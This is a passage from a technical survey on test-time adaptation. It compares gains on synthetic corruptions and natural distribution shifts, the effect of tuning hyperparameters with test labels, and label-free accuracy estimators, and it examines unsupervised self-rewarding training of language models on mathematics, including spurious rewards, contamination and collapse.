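Corruptions also imitate faults in real cameras, such as sensor noise, poor focus and heavy compression. In a workshop paper, *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested how well they represent real weather for semantic segmentation, the task of assigning a class to every pixel. They took models trained on ordinary street scenes and, without adapting them, compared their scores on artificially corrupted scenes with their scores on real driving images taken at night and in fog, rain and snow.

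Across models, the average score on the artificial corruptions correlated at 0.76 with the score on the real images. The correlation was 0.87 between artificial and real snow, but only 0.35 for fog. It was 0.27 between artificial brightness and real night, which is unsurprising because the corruption makes images lighter. The artificial corruptions were set to severity 3 because earlier work had found severity 5 too strong for the task. Many adaptation papers test only at severity 5.

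### Do results on corruptions predict results on natural images?

A correlation between raw scores can arise simply because better models do better on everything. Taori and colleagues remove this effect with a measure called effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted set − accuracy expected from the standard test set

Effective robustness is a model's accuracy on a shifted test set minus the accuracy expected from its ImageNet score. The expected accuracy comes from models trained without special attention to robustness. If such models with 76% on ImageNet typically score 63% on ImageNet-V2, a model with the same ImageNet accuracy that scores 65% has an effective robustness of two points.

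In an evaluation of 204 ImageNet models, again without adaptation, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 among models with special training or extra data. Agnihotri and colleagues' much higher figure doesn't necessarily conflict with this, because they compared raw scores and studied real weather, which resembles the corruptions far more closely than ImageNet-V2's re-collected photographs do.

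The benefit of training on synthetic changes also depends on the natural shift. Training with DeepAugment and AugMix gave 11.2 points of effective robustness on the renditions in ImageNet-R, but training on synthetic changes does little for ImageNet-V2. Taori and colleagues also found that some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted results on natural test sets better than others, but models trained on those corruptions were not substantially more robust on these sets. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) reports that some selections of corruptions predict robustness to natural shifts much better than the usual benchmarks do.

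All of these studies compare fixed models, so they measure robustness before adaptation rather than the gain from it. Alfarra and colleagues ran nine methods on both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, with the same network and no time limit, which allows a rough comparison of gains. The rank correlation between the gains on the two benchmarks is about 0.67. EATA gains the most on both, and plain BN adaptation is near the bottom on both. With only nine methods this is weak evidence, but it suggests that ImageNet-C can help somewhat in choosing a method for renditions.

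It is much less useful for predicting how large the gain will be, or even whether there will be one. Tent's gain on renditions is less than a quarter of its gain on corruptions, and SHOT gains 22.1 points on corruptions but loses 6.5 on renditions. Even the ranking of methods differs on Office-Home, where T3A was the best single-pass method in Yu and colleagues' benchmark, although it made no difference on ImageNet-C.

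## How much of the reported gain depends on tuning with test labels?

Choosing settings with the test labels raises accuracy by a few points on both corruptions and natural shifts, and on natural shifts that is often the whole gain. Developers of ordinary classifiers tune them on labeled validation images that resemble the test data. A TTA user has no such images, but someone still has to choose the learning rate, the number of gradient steps per batch and when to reset the model. Each method in TTAB, the benchmark of Zhao and colleagues, has between one and six such settings.

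### Two settings, one corruption

Zhao and colleagues ran Tent and SHOT on CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise, using 25 combinations of learning rate and number of steps per batch. The table gives the accuracy for 15 of them.

| Learning rate | Tent, 1 step | Tent, 3 steps | Tent, 5 steps | SHOT, 1 step | SHOT, 3 steps | SHOT, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 67.2% | 71.3% | 72.5% | 72.8% | 73.8% | 70.7% |
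| 0.001 | 69.6% | 73.4% | 73.7% | 74.0% | 70.4% | 61.0% |
| 0.005 | 73.3% | 70.8% | 33.7% | 57.8% | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| 0.01 | 66.7% | 38.5% | 30.5% | 25.3% | 21.6% | 22.6% |
| 0.05 | 26.7% | 16.9% | 19.4% | 10.8% | 11.7% | 11.5% |

Over the full grid of learning rates and step counts, the best and worst accuracies differ by 59.2 points for Tent and 64.4 for SHOT, whose worst result is no better than guessing among ten classes. Going from one step to five adds about four points to Tent's accuracy at a learning rate of 0.001 but removes almost 40 at 0.005. With one step, Tent does best at a learning rate of 0.005, but that rate leaves SHOT 16 points below its own best result.

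Tent is fairly safe at low learning rates. At the two lowest, all ten of its results lie between 67.2% and 73.7%, so a cautious user would lose at most 6.5 points on this corruption.

### Why labels for every batch don't solve the problem

In online adaptation, the model that receives the hundredth batch carries the changes from the 99 before it. Zhao and colleagues call this batch dependency. It means that a setting can work well early in a stream and badly later. In another of their experiments with SHOT on Gaussian noise, accuracy over the whole stream was 69.2% with one step per batch, 70.9% with three and 68.4% with five. They attribute the drop at five steps to adapting too far to earlier batches. (These figures don't match the grid, which has 74.0% for one step at the same learning rate, so something else must have differed between the two experiments.)

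Using true labels to select the model (oracle selection) doesn't remove this dependency. With oracle selection, SHOT's accuracy improved for the first several batches and then fell quickly. The same happened at other learning rates, and with Tent and NOTE. The version that is most accurate on one batch can be a poor starting point for the next. Random resets and penalties on weight changes reduce the damage, but they add settings that also need tuning.

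Selecting the best-scoring version of a model for each batch also inflates accuracy by chance. Suppose two models each have an error of 12.8%, like TTAB's source model on CIFAR-10.1, and make their mistakes independently. Over batches of 64 images, each model's accuracy varies with a standard deviation of about 4.2 points. Keeping whichever model does better on each batch raises the measured accuracy by about 2.4 points, although neither model has improved. Successive versions of one model share most of their mistakes, which makes the effect smaller, but TTAB chooses among dozens of versions, which makes it larger.

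On CIFAR-10.1, SHOT with a restart before every batch and selection by test label has an error of 11.8%, one point lower than the source model's. Selecting by label could produce a gain that small by chance, but not the 22.7 points that the same procedure gains on CIFAR-10-C.

### Five ways to choose without test labels

Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, measured how much accuracy remains when nobody uses the test labels for tuning. They compared five rules for choosing the settings:

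- **Source accuracy:** choose the adapted model that is most accurate on labeled images from the original distribution.
- **Another benchmark:** use the settings that work best on ImageNet-C, as Rusak and colleagues did with its held-out corruptions. When ImageNet-C is itself the test set, tune on CIFAR-100-C.
- **Entropy:** choose the settings that give the most confident predictions.
- **Consistency:** choose the settings whose predictions change least when the images are altered.
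- **Neighbourhood density:** choose the settings under which images with similar features also get similar predictions.

The first rule needs source data, so it falls outside fully test-time adaptation. Cygert and colleagues also tried choosing settings with the labels of 100 random test images and, as an upper bound, with all the test labels. For the upper bound, they used one combination of settings for the whole stream instead of selecting settings for every batch, as TTAB does.

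They tested Tent, EATA, SAR, MEMO, AdaContrast, LAME and RMT-SF, a contrastive method that doesn't replay source images. LAME needs no tuning here. For each of the other six methods, they tried eight combinations of learning rate and momentum, with eight more for EATA and SAR. Batches held ten images, and the corruptions came one after another, without resetting the model between them. The next table gives the change in accuracy, in points, relative to the source model.

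| Method | Settings chosen with | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C | DomainNet126 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | Test labels | +6.6 | +13.4 | −2.5 | +2.8 | +0.2 |
| Tent | Source accuracy | +6.4 | +10.0 | −4.8 | +1.3 | 0.0 |
| EATA | Test labels | +8.9 | +18.0 | −0.3 | +6.9 | +0.2 |
| EATA | Source accuracy | +8.2 | +10.9 | −4.5 | +1.0 | 0.0 |
| SAR | Test labels | +6.5 | +13.3 | −2.0 | +5.8 | +0.2 |
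| SAR | Source accuracy | +5.9 | +9.2 | −5.0 | +0.9 | 0.0 |
| MEMO | Test labels | +7.7 | +7.0 | −0.7 | +4.7 | +4.5 |
| MEMO | Source accuracy | +7.1 | +6.2 | −0.7 | +4.2 | +4.2 |

Tuning Tent, EATA and SAR by source accuracy instead of test labels lowers their average gain by 2.7 points on the two corruption benchmarks and 2.5 on the three natural sets. The gap between the two kinds of shift therefore stays at almost ten points. But the methods still gain an average of 8.4 points on corruptions, down from 11.1, while on natural shifts an average gain of 1.3 points becomes a loss of 1.2.

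Better tuning wouldn't close the gap between synthetic corruptions and natural shifts. On DomainNet126, six of the seven methods do worse than the source model even when tuned with the test labels, and the seventh, AdaContrast, gains only 1.8 points. Yu and colleagues found a gain for Tent on that dataset, but they used batches of 64 and ran each pair of domains separately.

Settings tuned on corruptions can also work well on natural images. With settings tuned on ImageNet-C, five of the six tuned methods match their best possible accuracy on ImageNet-R's renditions, and the sixth, MEMO, comes within 0.1 points. This supports the protocol of Rusak and colleagues and means poor tuning doesn't explain why gains on renditions are smaller.

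Settings transfer less well between the two corruption benchmarks, which use different networks. EATA tuned on CIFAR-100-C reaches 14.6% accuracy on ImageNet-C, below the source model's 18.0%. SAR tuned on ImageNet-C reaches 45.7% on CIFAR-100-C, below the source model's 53.6%.

### When the selection rule picks a collapsed model

Choosing the settings that give the lowest entropy is the worst rule for Tent. It leads to 1.5% accuracy on ImageNet-C and 11.0% on ImageNet-R, because a fully collapsed model has the lowest entropy. Such a model is also perfectly consistent, and choosing settings by consistency leaves AdaContrast with 3.9% accuracy on ImageNet-C.

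Cygert and colleagues therefore advise against selecting hyperparameters by the quantity that a method already optimizes. They recommend consistency for methods that minimize entropy, and neighbourhood density for methods trained to be consistent. They say this works fairly well, but there are large exceptions. Selecting by consistency leaves EATA 12.6 points below its best result on ImageNet-C, and SAR 4.8 points below the source model on CIFAR-100-C.

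MEMO is the only method they found robust to the choice of rule. It stays within 2.7 points of its best result on all five test sets and under all five rules, because it restores the source model at every step, so damage can't accumulate. But it takes about 38 times as long as Tent on ImageNet-C.

MEMO's gain of 4.5 points on ImageNet-V2 is unusually large for a natural shift and may not come from adaptation. The source model in this study has 58.7% accuracy there, while other studies report 63.2% for an unadapted ResNet-50, the same accuracy MEMO reaches. A difference in how the studies crop or resize the images could explain the gain.

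Settings that suit a short stream can also fail on a longer one, under both synthetic and natural shifts. Cygert and colleagues tuned Tent on ImageNet-C at its normal length, then tested it on streams that repeated the test data ten times. Tent's accuracy was 28.7% on CIFAR-100-C, where the best settings gave 60.4%. On ImageNet-R, it was 20.2%, compared with 36.2% for the source model.

Tuning with only 100 labeled test images usually leads to settings within one point of the best, although such a small sample measures accuracy only to within several points. It works because most of the benefit comes from avoiding collapsed models, which are easy to recognize. On ImageNet-V2, where the settings differ by less, tuning this way yields versions of Tent, EATA and SAR that are 0.4 to 1.0 points worse than the source model.

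### Predicting accuracy from agreement

A user with some of the original data can estimate accuracy on the new data. Earlier work found that if many networks are plotted by their accuracy on old and new data, the points often lie near a straight line. Both accuracies first go through the probit function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Agreement, the share of images on which two networks give the same answer, often follows the same line, and measuring it takes no labels. The estimate therefore works like this:

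1. Measure how often pairs of networks agree on the old data and on the new data.
2. Fit a line to the probit values of these rates, which gives a slope a and an intercept b.
3. Measure a network's accuracy on labeled old data, and compute Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b.

With a = 0.75 and b = 0, a network with 95% accuracy on the old data should have about 89% on the new.

The linear relation between models' accuracy on the original data and on shifted data is weak for some shifts, including Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10-C and the hospital slides of Camelyon17. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2023) found that adaptation largely restores it. After adaptation with Tent, R² on Camelyon17 (the share of variation a linear fit explains) rises from 0.33 to 0.97 for accuracy and from 0.15 to 0.97 for agreement between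 models.

A result for linear classifiers suggests why. Let two classes be normally distributed around μ and −μ with covariance Σ. A classifier with weights θ is then right with probability Φ(m), where

m = θᵀμ / √(θᵀΣθ)

If a shift only multiplies μ by α and Σ by γ², then m becomes (α/γ) · m for every classifier, so all classifiers lie on one line with slope α/γ. A shift that changes the direction of μ or the shape of Σ affects m differently across classifiers, so they no longer all lie on one line.

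Kim and colleagues measured both properties for each class in the final features of networks on CIFAR-10-C with Gaussian noise. BN adaptation raised the cosine similarity between old and new class means from 0.69 to 0.99, and between old and new class covariances from 0.75 to 0.97. The slope predicted from α and γ was 0.751, and the fitted slope was 0.758. Re-estimating the statistics therefore realigns the individual classes for this corruption, which matching the overall distribution doesn't guarantee. Kim and colleagues give no such measurements for a natural shift.

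The following table gives the average error of the agreement-based estimate, in percentage points, together with Tent's actual gain in accuracy.

| Test set | Estimation error, no adaptation | Estimation error, after Tent | Gain from Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 5.9 | 0.8 | +16.0 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 7.2 | 0.9 | +17.9 |
| ImageNet-C | 6.0 | 4.6 | +23.8 |
| Camelyon17 | 13.5 | 2.3 | +19.7 |
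| iWildCam | 2.8 | 3.0 | +2.9 |

Kim and colleagues found a small gain on the camera-trap images of iWildCam, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured a 25-point loss for BN adaptation. The two results are hard to compare because Kim and colleagues average over several networks with a source error of about 50%, compared with 28% in the earlier study.

If accuracy on new data rises linearly with accuracy on old data across adapted versions of a network, the version that is most accurate on old data should also be the most accurate on new data. Kim and colleagues used this rule to choose Tent's settings, and their choices fell short of the best by an average of 0.4 points on CIFAR-10-C, 4.0 on ImageNet-C and 1.3 on ImageNet-R. Cygert and colleagues also chose Tent's settings by accuracy on old data and found similar shortfalls of 3.4 points on ImageNet-C and 1.5 on ImageNet-R. The shortfalls were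 much larger for EATA and SAR, which suggests that the rule is less reliable for methods with more settings.

The relation also has limits. On ImageNet-C, versions of Tent with very small learning rates, such as 0.00001, lie off the line, and choosing the learning rate by source accuracy gives a result 9.7 points worse than the best. With T3A, which adapts only the classifier, R² for agreement is 0.46 on Gaussian noise. Networks with layer normalization follow the line less closely than adapted networks with BN. The estimate also needs several networks and some source data, though 5% of the original data was enough.

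### Predicting accuracy from changed answers

Press and colleagues propose an estimator, Weighted Flips, that needs only one network and no source data at the time of use. Because entropy minimization works by tightening clusters of images, it should change few answers if the network already separates the new images well. The estimator works in four steps:

1. The unadapted network classifies 1,000 test images.
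2. RDumb adapts the network for 1,000 steps, and the adapted network classifies the same images again.
3. Each changed answer counts in proportion to how confident the network was in its first answer, relative to the other images. The sum is x.
4. A curve turns x into an accuracy: 0.00036x² − 0.32x + 75.66.

Press and colleagues fitted the curve beforehand on labeled ImageNet images and the held-out corruptions of ImageNet-C. The curve predicts 75.7% accuracy when there are no changes, which is close to a ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and about 26% when the sum is 200.

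For a ResNet-50, the estimator's average error is 4.8 points on ImageNet-C, 4.7 on ImageNet-V2, 1.9 on ImageNet-R and 1.7 on ImageNet-Sketch. The error is largest on ImageNet-A, at 21.6 points. Since the ResNet-50 classifies practically none of those photographs correctly, the estimated accuracy must have been about 22%. Over 23 datasets, the error averages 5.75 points, compared with 8.17 for the next best method.

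An older estimator is more accurate on several natural sets. It learns a confidence threshold and estimates accuracy as the share of images whose confidence is above it. Its error is below half a point on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, but reaches 36 points on infographics and 20.5 on ImageNet-A. A user without labels can't tell whether the error is small or large.

Weighted Flips estimates how accurate the network was before adaptation, so it can't show whether adaptation helped. Average confidence isn't a reliable alternative after entropy minimization. In Kim and colleagues' ImageNet-C tests, average confidence differed from true accuracy by 2.9 points after BN adaptation, but by 12.7 after Tent and 34.4 after ETA, which both minimize entropy.

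### Which gains a user could confirm

Gains on corruptions are usually much larger than the errors of these estimators, but gains on natural shifts often aren't. Tent gains 23.8 points on ImageNet-C, far more than an estimation error of 4.6, but its 2.9-point gain on iWildCam is no larger than the error there. When a user compares the estimates from before and after adaptation, their errors may partly cancel. Kim and colleagues ranked five methods correctly on CIFAR-10-C using estimated accuracies, but they report no such ranking for a natural shift.

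Labeling a small sample is a more dependable check. If adaptation turns right answers wrong or wrong answers right on 15% of the images, a three-point gain needs about 660 labeled images to be two standard errors above zero. If it does so on 30% of the images, a 20-point gain needs fewer than 30.

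## Do the same limits appear when language models train on their own unlabeled answers?

Several of the same limits appear in language models. They can raise their scores on mathematics problems by training on their own answers, but the gains depend heavily on the starting model. On large problem sets, the gains usually turn into losses if training continues. Part of the reported improvement comes from learning to finish a solution in the format the scoring program requires.

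A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. Most methods for training a model on its own answers use reinforcement learning. The model writes several solutions to a question, a rule gives each solution a numerical reward, and training makes the solutions with above-average rewards more likely. The standard rule compares the final answer with the correct one, while the unlabeled versions compute the reward from the model's own output.

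### Confidence or agreement as the reward

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to lower the entropy of a model's token probabilities. EM-FT minimizes this entropy directly by gradient descent, much as Tent does. EM-RL uses low entropy as the reward in reinforcement learning. EM-INF leaves the parameters unchanged and instead takes 5 to 15 gradient steps on each token's logits, stopping if the entropy reaches a set minimum, before sampling the token. As with an entropy step on one image's logits, these steps never change which token is most likely, so EM-INF works only because the model samples at random.

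*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) rewards self-certainty, which measures how far the token probabilities are from an even spread. For a vocabulary of V tokens, it is

self-certainty = −ln V − (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_V) / V

averaged over the tokens of a solution. With four tokens, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08, and probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 give 0.05.

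The third kind of reward is agreement. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, train a model on the test questions themselves:

1. The model writes 64 solutions to each question.
2. A program extracts the final answers, and the most common one becomes the pseudo-label.
3. Solutions that end in this answer get a reward of 1, and all others get 0.
4. The model takes a reinforcement learning step on 32 of the solutions.

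Zuo and colleagues repeat this for 10 to 80 passes over the test set, so TTRL is closer to multi-epoch source-free adaptation than to Tent's single pass. They list learning from a continuous stream, which they call test-time adaptation, as future work.

Language-model researchers have themselves noted the resemblance to the vision methods. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trace confidence rewards to Tent, and *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents TTRL as a way to adapt to shifted test inputs. The more specific parallels are mostly inferences from separate experiments, since none of these papers tests both vision and language models.

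### A right majority and a wrong one

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 12 and the model writes ten solutions. Six end in 12, three in 15 and one in 9. The majority answer is correct, and the average reward is 0.6. The six correct solutions get rewards 0.4 above the average and the four wrong ones get rewards 0.6 below it, so training raises the share of correct solutions from 60% towards 100%.

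On another question with the same correct answer, five solutions end in 15, three in 12, one in 9 and one in 20. Now the five solutions with the wrong answer 15 get the reward, and the three right ones fall 0.5 below the average. He and colleagues derive how far one round of training could push this. Training includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the current model. If the model fully optimized the reward, the majority answer's share p would change to p′, where

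p′ / (1 − p′) = e^(1/β) · p / (1 − p)

With e^(1/β) = 2, the share of the wrong answer would go from 50% to 67% and then 80%, while the share of the right one would fall from 30% to 20% and then 12%. They prove that the model ends up giving only the initial majority answer, provided that the majority never changes and its share rises in every round. (As stated, these conditions are slightly too weak, because a share can keep rising and still level off below 100%.)

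This training would raise average accuracy on the two questions from 45% to 50%, even though the majority answer is right on only one of them both before and after training. Papers on language models mostly report pass@1, the average accuracy of single solutions, so this sharpening counts as a gain. An image classifier's accuracy depends only on its top class, so the same sharpening would not change it.

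The untrained model's majority vote is therefore a fairer baseline than its pass@1. Zuo and colleagues report that, after training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model beat this baseline by more than 20 points on AMC competition problems. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used the same reward but found relatively limited gains when they compared majority votes before and after test-time training.

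When the majority answer is wrong, some rewards can still be right. In the second example, the solutions that ended in 9 and 20 correctly got 0. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit" and think it explains why TTRL works on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems. At the start, a 7-billion-parameter model's majority answer was right on only 37% of the problems, but 92% of the rewards were right. However, only 12.9% of the model's solutions were correct, so giving every solution 0 would make about 87% of the rewards right without teaching the model anything. And whenever the pseudo-label is wrong, every correct solution gets 0.

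### Reported gains

The next table shows the model accuracies that Zuo and colleagues reported before and after TTRL. MATH-500 contains 500 competition-style problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level, multiple-choice science questions. Alibaba develops the Qwen models, and Meta develops the Llama models.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7% → 15.8% | 28.6% → 48.9% | 32.7% → 73.0% | 24.9% → 26.1% |
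| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 32.6% → 59.3% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |

Entropy minimization does about as well on Qwen but not on Llama. Agarwal and colleagues trained the models on 35,000 mathematics questions and tested them on five other sets. The table gives average accuracy across the five sets (the Llama averages are computed from the separate scores for each set).

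| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9% | 19.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with correct answers | 43.9% (+19.0) | 25.6% (+6.1) |
| EM-FT | 40.2% (+15.3) | 20.5% (+0.9) |
| EM-RL, entropy of each token | 42.9% (+18.0) | 19.9% (+0.3) |
| EM-RL, probability of the whole solution | 41.6% (+16.7) | 20.5% (+0.9) |

"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning" suggests that Llama lacks some of the reasoning behaviors that Qwen has, which makes Llama's confidence a poor guide to correctness. The EM-RL results also depend on using a validation set to choose when to stop training, so they aren't a pure test of training without labels.

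EM-INF has the most striking result, but also some of the weakest evidence. It raises Qwen2.5-32B's score on the full problems of SciCode, a scientific programming test, from 4.6% to 10.7%, above GPT-4o's 9.2%. But scores on that test change in steps of about 1.5 points, so the lead over GPT-4o appears to be a single problem.

### Dependence on the starting model

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reran TTRL on ten models in *Spurious Rewards*. TTRL worked consistently on the Qwen models but, with few exceptions, gave no gain on Llama or on OLMo, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. This conflicts with the 5-to-15-point gains that Zuo and colleagues report for Llama on mathematics. The two teams used different settings, and neither result explains the other.

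The stage of training also matters, though the evidence is mixed. *No Free Lunch* (2025) finds that rewards from the model itself help base models early in training but do little for instruction-tuned ones, which have already learned to follow requests. TTRL, however, gained about ten points on two models that had already received extensive further training, but it had the advantage of training directly on the test questions.

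He and colleagues measured how long a model lasts before majority-vote training ruins it. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B by about step 200, while a Qwen model with further training on worked solutions remained stable. Across seven models, those that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training with correct answers. He and colleagues say this test needs no labels, but they define failure as the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards match the true ones, which can't be checked without the correct answers.

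SHOT similarly harmed weak image classifiers and improved stronger ones, though the parallel with language models is an inference.

### A starting score that is too low

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards* and three papers on confidence rewards. Most of the papers reported an accuracy for the starting model that was well below its official or independently measured accuracy. Some trained models scored below the starting model's correctly measured accuracy. Better prompts, sampling settings and answer extraction could have produced the same improvement without training.

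*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports gains across model families, but acknowledges that Qwen2.5-Math models often start at or near zero because they don't follow the instructions, which makes their gains very large. In other papers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B starts between 43.8% and 49.4% on MATH-500.

Zuo and colleagues' results by difficulty level support the same conclusion. Before TTRL, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 36.3% of the middle ones, which would be odd if mathematical skill were the only limit. Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a cutoff at 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and accuracy on these problems rose to 71.2%. Many of the original solutions had probably run until the cutoff or ended without a readable answer. On the hardest problems, accuracy rose only from 22.3% to 39.2%.

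A fault of this kind resembles noise or haze in images because it affects nearly every question in the same way, and one small change to the model corrects it everywhere. This comparison is an inference, but it would explain why gains are largest on easy questions that the model could already have answered. Shao and colleagues measured the effect of format alone by rewarding any solution with a non-empty answer box, right or wrong. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 13.8 points on MATH-500, about half of what it gained from majority-vote rewards.

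Raising entropy can improve performance, as can lowering it. Tianle Wang, in *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance*, discusses an experiment in which training with an entropy term as the only reward improved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by 27.4% on MATH-500. If opposite objectives both raise the score, the improvement isn't evidence that confidence identifies correct answers.

### Rewards without information

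*Spurious Rewards* takes this argument furthest. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five rewards and tested it on MATH-500, where it started at 49.4%.

| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| 1 for the correct answer | +29.1 |
| 1 for the majority answer of the untrained model | +27.1 |
| 1 for an incorrect majority answer | +24.1 |
| 1 or 0 at random | +21.4 |
| 1 for any answer in a box | +13.8 |

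The random reward contains no information about the questions, yet it produces nearly four fifths of the gain from majority votes, so a large gain on this model and test is weak evidence that a reward works. The random and incorrect rewards mostly fail on Llama and OLMo.

Shao and colleagues link the gains to Qwen2.5-Math's tendency to reason by writing Python code without running it. Solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time and those without it 28.0%, and training raised the share with code from 65% to 90% or more. This shift can't explain all of the gains, because if both accuracies had stayed the same, a share of 90% would have raised overall accuracy by only about 8 points, and a share of 100% by 11.5. The later conference version of *Spurious Rewards* adds that GRPO, the training algorithm, limits the size of its updates in a way that favours behaviours that are already common,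 even when the rewards are random.

Another explanation is that the model had seen the test problems during its original training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in this field to such contamination. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) claims to locate the layers of the Qwen network where meaningless rewards trigger memorized answers. However, it treats questions as leaked if the model gets them wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of the conclusion.

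The AIME results of Shao and colleagues fit the contamination explanation fairly well. On the 2024 problems, training with random rewards or incorrect rewards raised scores by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct answers. On the 2025 problems, which postdate the models' training data, every reward other than correct answers changed scores by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. However, AIME has so few problems that each is worth about three points, and the two years may differ in difficulty.

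Contamination is unlikely to explain all of the gains. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports that about ten steps of entropy minimization on a single unlabeled question improved the mathematics, logic and coding of a 7-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on data without the test problems. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also studies random rewards on data that its authors believe Qwen had not seen, and concludes that lower entropy can stabilize training but can't replace a genuine reward.

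MATH-500 with a Qwen model thus resembles ImageNet-C with a plainly trained ResNet-50, because both pairings of test and model leave a lot of room for simple fixes to improve the score. None of these papers makes that comparison. The reasons also differ, since memorization of the test data is a suspected factor for Qwen but not for ResNet-50.

### Early gains and later collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority-vote rewards on DAPO, a collection of about 17,000 competition problems, and tested it on three other sets. Accuracy at first rose as fast as it did when the rewards were based on correct answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the accuracy that training with correct answers eventually reached, and then fell sharply. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. Because its sampled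 answers always match, such a model receives the highest possible reward, just as a classifier that assigns every image to one class has zero entropy.

He and colleagues, whose team includes the lead author of TTRL, found this rise and fall with all five rewards they tested on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Their most stable settings only delayed the collapse to about 1,000 steps. The rewards failed in different ways:

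- Majority votes and self-certainty declined gradually.
- Rewarding the probability of the whole solution led to very short answers, because every additional token lowers the product of the probabilities.
- Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.

Accuracy changes in a way that resembles the two phases Press and colleagues measured in image classifiers, though this comparison is again an inference. A classifier returns a single label, so its output can't become shorter or repetitive.

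Collapse is easier to detect early in these experiments than in vision. In Shafayat and colleagues' training, the share of agreeing answers and the distance from the original model both jumped just as accuracy began to fall, and a user can measure both without labels. High agreement alone is not a warning, because it also occurs in harmless training on small sets. Shafayat and colleagues recommend using labels to decide when to stop training, and found that 1% of DAPO, or about 174 problems, was enough to find a good stopping point. Choosing settings without any labels remains unsolved for these methods, as it does for image classifiers.

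They also tested two remedies that need no labels. Computing the majority answers once, before training began, kept training stable and gave about the same accuracy as updating them. Training only on the one-third of problems with the strongest majorities delayed the collapse past three passes over the data. The first remedy keeps the model close to the original model, as weight penalties and resets do in vision, and the second works like EATA's entropy filter.

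### Why small test sets are safer

In He and colleagues' tests, the model collapsed when it trained on larger sets of problems. They trained for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems but led to collapse with 512 or more. Training on the 40 problems of AMC was also stable, which may explain why papers that train on the test set report so few failures.

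The way the reward is computed may explain why the size of the question set matters. Once all of the model's solutions to a question agree, every reward equals the average and the question no longer changes the model. A small set soon reaches that point on every question, while a large one keeps supplying new disagreements, which the model can easily remove by giving the same answer to everything. Tent has no such stopping point, but a vision method can also look safe on a short stream and fail on a longer one, as ETA did.

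He and colleagues also trained a model on 32 problems chosen because almost all of its majority answers to them were wrong. The model became consistent in its wrong answers to these problems, yet its accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC rose. Similarly, when Press and colleagues ran Tent on only the noisy images that the model had misclassified, it kept most of its gain, probably because the images shared the same noise. In mathematics, the model may carry over the format and style of a finished solution from one problem to another. He and colleagues instead argue that sharpening helps on any new problem where confidence and correctness agree.

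When the model trained on 25 problems one at a time, its most likely answer changed from wrong to right on only two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training made the model more certain of the answer it already gave.

### Results outside mathematics

TTRL changes scores on GPQA by between −1.4 and +4.9 points, far less than on mathematics. The multiple-choice format may be part of the reason. Wrong answers can't spread out as much over a few options as they can over all numbers, so a wrong majority will more often be large.

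Agarwal and colleagues found that EM-FT lowered accuracy from 18.4% to 17.2% on LiveCodeBench, a coding test with regularly updated problems. They suggest that new problems differ too much from the model's original training data, much like the argument about natural shifts in vision. But EM-RL raised accuracy on the same test to 24.5%, so novelty alone can't explain the failure. Another task asks whether a particular person would agree with a new statement, given other statements that person has made. Confidence is a poor guide here because the right answer differs from person to person, and all three versions of entropy training stayed within half a point of the starting 65.9%.

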